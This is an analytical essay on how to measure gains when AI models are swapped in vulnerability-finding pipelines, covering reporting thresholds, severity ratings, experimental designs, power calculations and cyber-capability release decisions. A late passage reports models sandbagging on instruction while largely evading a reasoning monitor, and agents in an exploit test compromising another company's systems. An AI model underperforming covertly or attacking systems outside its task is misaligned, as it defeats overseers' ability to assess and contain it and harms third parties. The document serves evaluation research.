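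Mozilla had to rearrange its work even for the smaller search with Opus 4.6. Axios quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying the organisation mobilised "as sort of an incident response", drawing on several engineering teams to sort and fix more than 100 bugs. Mozilla reports that more than 100 people contributed code to the later work with Mythos Preview. The number of fixes shipped in April depended on those people as well as on the model.

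Security work took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort in November, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to foreign press reports cited in 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. If the team stayed the same size, it spent about 2.7 times as many hours on this work.

The number of fixes seems to have grown faster than that. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 167 security patches in Firefox 159, which came out two weeks after the previous version. At the 2025 rate of 20 to 30 fixes a month, two weeks would have brought 10 to 15, so Firefox 159 had 11 to 17 times as many. Each fix probably took much less work than in 2025, but one release is weak evidence, and the newer bugs may have been easier to fix.

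### Ability and willingness to report

A total can also rise because a model, or the people running it, became less cautious about what to report. Signal detection theory separates willingness to report from the ability to detect. Two radar operators may see equally well, yet one reports every faint blip and the other waits until he is sure. The first will report more aircraft but will also mistake more flocks of birds for aircraft.

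Suppose a model inspects 10,000 sites in a codebase, 200 of which contain a real flaw, and gives each site a suspicion score. The scores of sound sites follow a bell curve centred on 0. Those of flawed sites follow a bell curve centred on d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A larger d′ means that the two kinds of site are easier to tell apart, so d′ measures ability. The model reports every site that scores above a cut-off c, which gives

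true finds = 200 × [1 − Φ(c − d′)]

false finds = 9,800 × [1 − Φ(c)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Invented example | True finds | False finds | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, cut-off at 2 | 100 | 223 | 31% |
| d′ = 2, cut-off at 1 | 168 | 1,555 | 10% |
| d′ = 3, cut-off at 2 | 168 | 223 | 43% |
| d′ = 3, cut-off at 3 | 100 | 13 | 88% |

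Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1 raises the true finds from 100 to 168 with no change in ability, but it produces 1,555 false finds. A more able model with the old cut-off also makes 168 true finds, with 223 false ones. Counting only true finds therefore can't distinguish greater ability from a lower cut-off. It can also miss a real improvement, as the last row shows. The model there is more able than in the first row but also more cautious, so it still makes 100 true finds, and the improvement appears only as fewer false finds.

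The lower cut-off also raises the number of reports to review from 323 to 1,723. If reviewers can still check only 323 and take them in random order, they confirm about 32 real flaws, down from 100. Lowering the cut-off therefore increases the number of confirmed flaws only if there are enough reviewers for the extra reports, or if the reports are ordered so that enough of the real flaws come early. Organisations that lower the cut-off and hire reviewers at the same time will see the largest increase.

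To calculate d′, a tester needs to know how often the model reports flaws in flawed code and how often it reports them in sound code. Fort ran models on the flawed and repaired versions of the FreeBSD code, 18 times each. The bare models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 on the repaired code. In a scaffold with filtering, the counts were 13 and 1. With the standard small correction for rates of exactly 100%, d′ was about 1.5 for the bare models and 2.0 in the scaffold. The detection rate fell even though ability rose, because the scaffold was much more cautious about reporting flaws. Both d′ values are rough because each rate comes from only 18 runs and combines several models.

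Field reports rarely include enough data for even a rough calculation. Mozilla reported 271 bugs from Mythos Preview but not how many candidates its pipeline or engineers rejected. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether the search with the new model used a stricter or looser cut-off than earlier searches.

### Rules that changed along the way

Reporting rules changed several times in 2026, sometimes for the same software. Ben Asher and colleagues recount that Mozilla invited Anthropic's team to send its Firefox findings in bulk, including crashes that might have no security implications. This lowered the threshold for reporting and left the sorting to engineers who knew the code better.

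The invitation probably also affected the total of 22 vulnerabilities, which is the baseline in the twelvefold Firefox ratio. The model found crashes much faster than people could validate them. If the team had kept validating each crash, it would have submitted far fewer than 112 reports in two weeks, and Mozilla might have confirmed fewer than 22 vulnerabilities.

Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports without reviewing them first. By May, it had sent 1,129 such reports, compared with 467 that people had validated. The total of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities was more than three times what it would have been if only validated reports had counted. In November, unreviewed reports still made up 3,225 of the 5,087 total, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives.

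Severity has its own threshold. Mozilla says it rates bugs by their crash symptoms instead of building exploits because this lowers the risk of dismissing a bug that later proves exploitable and leaves more time for finding and fixing other bugs. This is sensible for a browser maker, because an unnecessary fix does much less harm than a successful attack.

The choice of reporting rule strongly affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.6 could find memory errors but almost never turned one into a working exploit. If Mozilla had counted only bugs that came with an exploit, Opus 4.6 would have scored close to zero and the step to Mythos Preview would have looked enormous. Under the crash rule, skill at writing exploits barely affects the count.

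Severity labels also have different meanings at different organisations. Mozilla makes no technical distinction between "high" and "critical" and reserves "critical" for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to have exploited. In Anthropic's ledger, "critical" is a higher grade of impact. Adding up critical findings from the two sources would therefore combine bugs classified by disclosure or exploitation with bugs classified by impact.

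Mozilla's change to its advisories had the largest effect on published numbers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* counts 41 CVE entries in the advisory for Firefox 150, three of which were groups of memory-safety bugs. Under Mozilla's newer rule, each of the 316 bugs in those groups would have received its own entry, and the advisory would have listed 354 entries for the same fixes, nearly nine times as many.

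Someone who compares the 41 entries for Firefox 150 with the 167 that Arghire reports for Firefox 159 would see a fourfold rise. Under the newer rule for both, the count fell by half, from 354 to 167. (Part of that fall comes from the faster release cycle.)

Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla made the change in anticipation of a possible revision of the CVE numbering rules. They also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves. Some browser makers don't publish any for such flaws. Such a vendor could adopt a much better model, fix hundreds more bugs and show no change in its CVE count.

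### Who decides what is serious

Garrity compared severity ratings for the findings in the ledger as of August that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If a team switched from human ratings to the model's in the same month as a model swap, the change in ratings alone would make the number of serious flaws appear to rise by nearly 80%.

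Help Net Security describes a smaller comparison by Echo, covering 27 findings with CVEs. Mythos Preview's rating differed from the maintainers' or independent scorers' in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, "critical", while the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. The attack required access to an account area that already held a privileged internal credential, so few attackers could attempt it. The model also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO "critical", while an outside firm rated it "high" and the maintainers "medium". Much of the gap is probably because it is hard to learn from a program's source code how people deploy it.

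Anthropic's November dashboard gives a much more favourable picture. It compares Claude's ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firms: critical | Firms: high | Firms: medium | Firms: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The severity ratings match exactly in 88% of cases. Claude rated 77% of these findings as high or critical, and the firms rated 76% that way, which would mean the model hardly exaggerates severity.

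But the table can't include everything the firms reviewed. By May, assessors had downgraded 493 real findings to below high severity after the model had rated them high or critical. The November table has only 57 such findings, so most of the earlier downgrades must be missing, unless somebody later revised them. This is probably because the table covers only findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes serious findings. Downgraded findings are then less likely to reach the ledger, so verification bias arises again at this later stage, and the comparison leaves out many of the model's mistakes.

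Maintainers' ratings are also imperfect. Anthropic points out that projects apply their own rules, so one maintainer may rate a flaw critical while another rates it low. Maintainers who are tired of reports may also raise their thresholds, as curl's did for low-severity vulnerabilities. When comparing two models, having the same people rate both models' findings by the same rules matters more than whose ratings are right. Ideally, the raters don't know which model produced which finding.

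### Clearer reports

A better model can also raise the yield by making its reports easier to check. Until recently, open-source projects mostly considered AI-written bug reports a nuisance. According to Mozilla, anyone can ask a model to find a problem with little effort, but a maintainer needs a long time to show that a plausible report is wrong.

The reports from Anthropic's team differed in that they came with reproducible tests, a point Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* stresses. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, Firefox engineers said that minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the flaw and proposed patches helped them trust the results. An engineer who can run a short test and watch the browser crash can tell that something is wrong without following the model's reasoning.

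The effect on the yield is easy to calculate. If reviewers have H hours and each report takes t hours, they can check

R = H / t

reports. With 400 hours and four hours per report, they check 100, and if half are real they confirm 50. Suppose a new model finds the same flaws with the same accuracy but writes reports that take two hours. The same reviewers then check 200 and confirm 100. The yield doubles although the chance of finding any given flaw hasn't changed. (There must be enough candidates waiting, as there are in Anthropic's scan.)

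Reports that are easier to review may help an overloaded security team more than a higher detection rate would. They may explain some of the increase in Firefox fixes, since Mozilla found that newer models also explained bugs better. A benchmark that only checks whether a model finds a flaw would not measure this gain, and an organisation with spare reviewers would notice little difference. Well-written reports without a working test could even add to the review work, because a false report takes longer to dismiss when it reads well.

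## How to run a model swap as an experiment

An organisation that plans a model swap can avoid most of these biases, because it still has the old model and can decide which model searches what. The table ranks five designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it assumes | One way it fails in a live pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after count | Nothing else that affects the yield changed with the model | The budget grows in the same month |
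| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued | The switch is gradual, so it has no clear date |
| Difference-in-differences | Without the swap, both groups would have changed alike | The team that swaps first also gets more staff |
| Both models on the same frozen code | Both models work under the same conditions | Reviewers reject the second model's report as a duplicate of the first model's |
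| Random assignment of files to models | The model searching one file doesn't affect the results in another | A fix for one model's finding also removes a flaw from a file assigned to the other |

### Before-and-after counts and time series

A product test at Google Labs shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, added a planning step to a tool that designs app screens. For 54 days, randomly chosen users got the step and a control group didn't. Midway through, Google replaced the models behind the tool, and the control group's rate of server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. After the upgrade, the planning step raised the error rate by about 16% compared with the control group. If Google had introduced the step on the day of the upgrade and compared the weeks before and after, the step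 would have appeared to cut the error rate by about 71%.

An interrupted time series uses the trend before the swap to estimate what would have happened without it. If the swap happens at time T, the analyst fits

Yₜ = a + bt + cSₜ + dSₜ(t − T)

where Sₜ is 0 before the swap and 1 afterwards. The old trend has slope b, c is the sudden jump at the swap, and d is the change in slope. This needs many measurements before the swap. Mozilla's monthly chart has only two high months, February and March 2026, before the jump in April, which is too few to estimate a trend.

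Analysts can check the method by repeating the analysis with a false, earlier date for the change. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examines whether scientific writing changed after November 2022. For em dash use in its AI corpus, a false date in 2021 gave an effect half as large as the real date. The writing was already changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of language models.

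A gradual rollout makes it unclear which date counts as the start. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) covers a platform that tested its AI feature on some users for about six months before the full launch, so the researchers had to choose a date. The trend in petition outcomes seemed to improve after that date, but it also improved in countries without the feature.

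### Difference-in-differences

Those countries served as a control group. Difference-in-differences builds such a group into the estimate by subtracting the control group's change from the change in the group that swapped. For counts of flaws, it often makes more sense to divide:

gain = (swapped team after / before) ÷ (other team after / before)

Suppose one team swaps models and goes from 20 findings a month to 60, while a team that keeps the old model goes from 20 to 30 because the company raised everyone's budget. The estimated gain from the swap is a factor of 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2.

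The closest real example occurred in June 2026, when a US export-control directive cut off all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes that developers merged into their projects within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

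This is good evidence against a large effect on merging, but weak evidence about capability. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their changes, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample Hua checked, 95% of the merges were by the person who wrote the change. Hua also compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had Fable 5. The difference should have been zero, but the estimate was −2.6 points. This could be chance, though it is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

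Groups can also affect each other. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users moved to Opus 4.8, which the control group was using, and may have slowed it down for everyone. Hua's daily adjustment removes this effect if it was equal in both groups. In a vulnerability pipeline, two teams may share reviewers. If the new model floods them with reports, the other team's findings wait longer, that team's count falls, and the new model looks better than it is.

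### Both models on the same code

Running both models on one frozen copy of the code removes the need to find a comparable team. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of model and agent software each search the same version of a real codebase twice for security flaws. Three generations of Anthropic's Opus ran in the same agent software. The table gives averages per run, with costs calculated from the published cost per flaw.

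| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 / Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 37.0 | 35.5 | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| All security flaws | 65.0 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary bugs | 34.5 | 39.0 | 137.5 | 4.0 |
| Cost | $66 | $58 | $103 | 1.6 |

The gain in security flaws found from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 looks modest, and Opus 4.8 found fewer than its predecessor. But the budgets weren't equal, since Opus 5 cost about 56% more per run to find 18% more flaws. The two older models also ran once at high effort and once at maximum effort, while Opus 5 ran at high effort both times.

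### Random assignment of files

Mozilla gives each search job one target file, so a pipeline like Mozilla's could pair files that the ranking step rates as equally promising and randomly assign one file in each pair to the old model and the other to the new one. A larger budget or more reviewers would then benefit both models, and comparing them wouldn't require knowing everything else that changed that month.

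One model's work must not affect the files assigned to the other. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption "no interference" and finds that researchers rarely discuss it. Many flaws involve several files, so it may be safer to assign each model whole components of the program instead of individual files, although that leaves fewer units to compare.

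Random assignment ranks highest here because it works inside the live pipeline, with its real reviewers and deadlines. Frozen parallel runs measure detection alone more precisely, because both models are tested on the same flaws.

### Early access is not random

The timing of a swap usually depends on how good people expect the new model to be. Ziegler writes that Anthropic invited XBOW to test Mythos Preview because Anthropic thought the model was a significant advance. If organisations get early access mainly to models expected to be much better, the swaps they write about will show larger gains than the average swap.

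Developers also choose who gets access. Anthropic named its Glasswing launch partners in April 2026, among them Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Since October, it has also let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. The launch partners have more security staff than most organisations and know the new model is coming, so they can prepare for it.

People who adopt new models early do different work from those who don't. In Hua's data on ordinary upgrades, developers who switched in the week of a release had made 23.5% of their code changes as outsiders to the project, compared with 11.7% for those who didn't switch. An organisation with early access can't randomise its own selection, but it can randomly choose which teams or files get the new model first.

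### A protocol

Researchers who test fuzzers worked out much of this years ago. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) recommends running a baseline under the same conditions, repeating the runs and including programs with known bugs. None of the papers reviewed there followed all of its advice. For a model swap, the steps would be:

1. Freeze a copy of the code, and run both models on it without internet access so that neither can look up later fixes.

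2. Record the version of the scaffold, the prompts, the tools and the exact model version, and turn off automatic updates. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, taking away tools cut one model's score on a materials-science test from 74% to 38%. Starace fixed the model versions where providers allowed it and published every departure from the original plan.

3. Set equal budgets and state them in both tokens and money. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, a run of Opus 4.7 used 1.86 times as many tokens as a run of Opus 4.6 at a lower effort setting, and cost 5.67 times as much. For each Opus 4.7 run, an equal token budget would allow about two Opus 4.6 runs, and an equal money budget nearly six. Since both budgets can't be equal at once, the organisation should report the comparison each way.

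4. Plant known flaws in the copy, or use real ones that nobody has published, to estimate how many flaws each model misses. These also test the scaffold. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, built a file that six scaffolds dropped before the model saw its code, five of them without any notice. Two models in such a scaffold would both miss every flaw in that file, and their totals would give no hint of it.

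5. Hide which model wrote each report. Someone outside the review team should remove the names, put all the reports in one format and shuffle them. When both models find the same flaw, both get credit. Reviewers should also see a sample of what each model filtered out, because Galea Curmi and Wilde found that the models' own filtering lost about 10% of the confirmed findings.

6. Write down in advance what counts as a finding. Otherwise, someone with the Opus results above could choose a gain of 1.0, 1.2 or 4.0 after seeing the data.

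7. Add a second arm in which engineers re-tune the scaffold for the new model, with a fixed amount of time and on different code. Ziegler (2026), in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, reports that XBOW had to approach Opus 4.7 differently from its predecessor to get its full benefit. Giving the old model the same re-tuning time would show how much of any extra gain in this arm comes from tuning alone.

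8. Repeat every run. In Snyk's test, half of the reports that didn't match the reference list appeared in only one of five identical scans. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) recommends at least ten trials, or a calculation beforehand of how many the study needs.

### How many findings are enough

That calculation is short for counts. If a search finds λ flaws on average, independently of one another, the count varies between searches with a standard deviation of √λ. This noise grows with the count, so it is easier to work with the count's square root, whose standard deviation stays at about ½. Baguley recommends this approximation for rough estimates in *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts*.

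The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test detects a real gain four times out of five, and reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none. For this, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. If the new model finds g times as many flaws as the old one, then

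√(gλ) − √λ = 2.80 × 0.71 ≈ 1.98

λ = 3.92 / (√g − 1)²

| Gain to detect | Old-model finds needed | Expected new-model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 431 | 517 |
| 1.5-fold | 78 | 117 |
| 2-fold | 23 | 46 |
| 3-fold | 8 | 24 |

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the same rule with 3.92 rounded up to 4, which adds one or two finds to the middle rows. The approximation is poor for very small counts, so the last row is only a rough guide.

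The 22 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's Firefox search, used as a baseline, are barely enough to detect a doubling and far too few to detect a 1.5-fold gain. Fuzzing experiments often find even fewer bugs, with totals normally in single digits, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022). Detecting the 18% gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would take about 540 finds from the old model, but the two Opus 4.6 runs produced 130, and many of those were the same flaws found twice.

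Both models search the same frozen copy for the same fixed set of flaws, so the counts are somewhat less noisy than the formula assumes. Clustered bugs make the counts noisier, and this effect can be much larger. Programmers repeat their mistakes, so a model that notices one faulty pattern may find several bugs at once. Mozilla, for example, fixed several high-severity bugs in XSLT, a single feature for transforming documents.

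If bugs always came in groups of three that a model either found or missed together, 78 finds would be only 26 independent discoveries. The study would then need three times as many finds, 234 for a 1.5-fold gain and 69 for a doubling. Uneven groups with the same average size increase the number further, because the multiplier is the average squared group size divided by the average group size. If half the groups contain one bug and half contain five, the average is still three, but the multiplier is 13 / 3 ≈ 4.3, and the study needs about 340 finds for a 1.5-fold gain and 100 for a doubling.

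Counting each underlying mistake once reduces the problem. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this by grouping reports that shared a root cause. Baguley recommends simulation for anything more complicated than the basic calculation.

### Cost and unfixed flaws

Running a second model on the same code adds cost, but it can be cheap for a small target. Galea Curmi and Wilde's figures imply a total of roughly $2,600 for all 48 runs on about 150 files, partly at estimated prices. Repeating a search of a larger target, such as Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD, could cost up to another $20,000.

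Reviewing may cost more than searching. A study designed to detect a 1.5-fold gain should produce 195 real finds, 78 from the old model and 117 from the new one. Checking them at four hours each would take 780 hours, plus the time spent on false reports, although flaws that both models find need only one full review. An organisation that can't afford that much review could randomly assign each file in its normal search to one of the two models, so that each file is still searched by only one model.

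The ethical objection is more serious. If the old model finds a dangerous flaw on Monday and the new model won't search that code until Friday, nobody should leave users exposed all week to keep the comparison fair. But if the maintainers fix the flaw before Friday, the new model can't find it.

A frozen copy of the software lets maintainers fix the flaws the old model finds without removing them from the new model's test. The team reports each flaw as soon as reviewers confirm it, and the maintainers fix the live software on their usual schedule. The new model then searches the copy, where the flaws are still present, and gets credit for any it finds.

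Few people should have access to the copy, because it contains flaws that attackers could use against anyone who hasn't updated. Planted flaws must never reach the version that users install. Galea Curmi and Wilde withheld their target's name, file paths and details of individual flaws because some flaws weren't yet fixed. A copy also becomes less useful with age, because later models may have trained on the published fixes.

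Random assignment in a live pipeline raises an ethical problem, because half the files go to the model that turns out to be worse at finding flaws. The organisation can correct this by running the better model on those files when the study ends.

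## What field and laboratory evidence can decide about a release

An organisation that swaps models wants to know how much better the new one is, while a developer deciding whether to release a model, and to whom, mostly needs to know whether it can do certain dangerous things at all. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical, and OpenAI strengthens its safeguards when a model crosses one. Field results are a poor measure of the size of a gain. They can be excellent evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but they can't show that a model is safely below one.

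### Successes and failures

A model's capability is the best performance that anyone could get from it with a realistic budget. If P(s) is its performance in scaffold s, then

C = max P(s)

where the maximum covers every scaffold that somebody might build. Let T be the danger threshold. If P(s) ≥ T in a single scaffold, then C ≥ T, however badly the model does elsewhere. If P(s) < T in a single scaffold, C may still be above T, because a better scaffold may exist.

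A small gain in the field is especially weak evidence of safety. The yield can stay flat because the software has fewer flaws left to find, reviewers are in short supply, or the scaffold was tuned for the old model. None of these would stop an attacker who picks different software and needs only one working flaw.

Failed tests still count for something. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't cross the threshold, and that a test would reveal the capability with probability h if the model has it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the capability anyway is

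(1 − h) / (2 − h)

A failure lowers the developer's estimate from 50% to only 41% if h is 30%, but to 9% if h is 90%. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance, therefore matters most when the result is negative.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused many questions on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology and scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. Counting refusals as correct, which OpenAI does to get a cautious upper bound, raises the score to 90%.

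A model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The models were told to do this, so the result shows only that they can sandbag. Still, a model can fake a failure much more easily than an exploit that somebody else can run.

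A success proves only what happened in that run, though. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, for example, didn't have to get past the browser's sandbox.

### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI applied two different standards of proof to GPT-5. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI left GPT-5 below High in cybersecurity, where the model did about as well as the earlier o3 on hacking tests, but warned that better scaffolding could raise the results.

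XBOW's model swap later that month nearly doubled the number of live targets it hacked. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because XBOW's older models didn't include o3, which might also have done well in XBOW's agent.

A doubling also can't show which side of a threshold a model is on. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes High as including models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits. XBOW's agent came close to that description when it broke into live websites with GPT-5, but it had already done so with the older models. If breaking into those sites was enough for High, GPT-5 wasn't the first model to qualify.

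XBOW's result therefore shows that OpenAI's test was incomplete, but not that the rating was wrong. GPT-5 stayed below High in the scaffolds OpenAI tried. OpenAI's warning about better scaffolds was correct, and the company could have acted on it by treating the model as High until somebody tested it in a specialised agent, much as it did in biology.

OpenAI moved towards this approach within months. In August 2025, GPT-5 had scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, which seemed reassuringly low, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High. By September 2026 it had retired the capture-the-flag test because models scored too high for the results to be informative.

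### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Benchmarks such as Cybench were already saturated, so Anthropic based its argument about Mythos Preview on previously unknown flaws and working exploits. It also restricted access to the model. Axios reported that about 40 organisations had access, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing.

The dispute over how much of the rise in published flaws came from spending hardly affects the decision whether to release the model. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, which many criminal groups could afford. If the model can find serious flaws in well-audited software at that price, the danger is the same whether it increased the number of flaws found in Firefox twelvefold or twofold.

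Whether the restriction protects anyone depends on what attackers can already do with other models. If public models can find the same flaws for somewhat more money, withholding the new one only raises attackers' costs. Cloudflare found that other frontier models had identified a fair number of the same bugs, and Fort's cheap models found some real ones. The gap between Mythos Preview and other models was much wider for exploits, since Opus 4.6 had completed only two in the Firefox test. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was therefore a stronger reason to restrict it than its ability to find flaws.

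Restricting a release also delays wider access to similar capabilities only until competitors catch up. Anthropic estimated at the launch that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios, which reported within a month that GPT-5.5 had raised doubts about that estimate. GPT-5.5 turned out to be well behind the version that Anthropic's partners used. But the open-weight GLM 5.3 had almost caught up at developing browser-engine exploits by August, so the lead over a model that anyone can download lasted about four months for that task.

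### GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, one level above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is a rating of the model's ability, unlike Mozilla's "high" rating of the 81 Firefox flaws, as EconoTimes points out. News reports of the launch give the Firefox and Linux results alongside the rating but don't say that OpenAI based the rating on them.

The most detailed public evidence concerns a different model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a variant of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical two months earlier. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). A model that is better at hacking than a Critical model should also be Critical, so GPT-6 Cyber's rating probably follows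 largely from Astra's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had proof of Critical cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced after a few days of preliminary tests that it could not rule out that level of capability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring the model during training and testing. A lack of proof had led to the lower rating for GPT-5's hacking ability, but with Astra, OpenAI considered it enough to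 justify precautions.

The benchmark results alone would have been a weak basis for the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that memorised flaws inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the bug it was given, then recalled a different published bug and succeeded with that. On the newer version of the benchmark, with 20 recent bugs, Astra still outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

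Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on real software components. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

The most direct evidence came from long runs on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety but weren't allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research. Astra worked in OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold with up to 64 subagents, extra copies of the model that take on parts of the job. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

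The outside tester Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If its results had been the only evidence, Astra might have seemed to fall short of Critical. But Irregular's hardest group has only seven challenges. Even if they are a random sample of similar targets, zero successes in seven is consistent with a success rate of up to 35%:

1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

The two sets of results are compatible because they came from different targets and probably from different budgets. Any number of failed attempts elsewhere would not invalidate OpenAI's successes.

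The wording of the threshold is harder to satisfy, because it requires "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes successful attacks on two, a browser and an operating system, so concluding that the model can attack many relies on judgement and on the other tests. "Without human intervention" also slightly overstates the model's independence in the browser attack, since experts had to notice the missing protections and ask for a second attempt. The rating still seems reasonable, because it would be dangerous to wait for a long list of successful attacks before assigning it.

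The Linux results for GPT-6 Cyber are impressive but don't settle the question either, because all 948 exploits are for a single system. They do show a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 166 in July. Shao reports that 588 of the 948 exploits were for previously unknown flaws. The model might partly have remembered the other 360, but the 588 alone are 3.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's total.

### Field and laboratory evidence compared

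| | Field evidence | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | First successes within hours or days, reliable counts after months | Days to weeks, before release |
| Coverage | Real software with real defences, but only where the organisation chose to look | Only the tasks in the test, which models may saturate |
| Miss rate | Unknown | Known if the tester knows all the answers |
| Memorisation | Impossible for a flaw that nobody knew about | A serious risk unless the flaws are newer than the training data |
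| Who measures | Usually the developer or customers it selected, with maintainers confirming the flaws | Developers and outside testers such as AISI |
| Cost | From about $20,000 to $1.2 million for the large searches described earlier, plus review | About $25,000 for Mythos Preview's three runs at each ExploitBench bug |
| Checking by outsiders | Possible for each flaw after its fix, rarely possible for the total | Possible if the test and the model are available |

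The costs are closer than they might seem, because difficult laboratory tests also require long runs.

Laboratory tests can cause harm too. OpenAI reports that agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore need strong containment, which adds to their cost and may limit who can run them.

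Some of the best evidence combines features of field and laboratory evidence. In OpenAI's browser run and Irregular's FrontierCyber, testers tested a model on real software with unknown flaws, but in isolation and before release. The developer doesn't have to wait for customers to use the model, and doesn't need a miss rate to establish that the model can succeed.

Miss rates matter more when a developer wants to argue that a model is not dangerous. A model that misses 98% of known, representative flaws in several well-tuned scaffolds is probably less dangerous than one that misses 40%. But finding 2% of flaws may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand targets.

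### Thirty days before release, ninety days to disclose

Public field evidence takes a long time to arrive. Researchers who report a vulnerability customarily give the maintainers 90 days, and sometimes longer, to fix it before they publish the details. The US government has much less time to test new models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

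If a tester finds a flaw on the first of those 30 days and the maintainers need the full 90 to patch it, the public can't see the details until 60 days after the model's release. Many flaws take longer to patch. By November 2, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported from its open-source scan.

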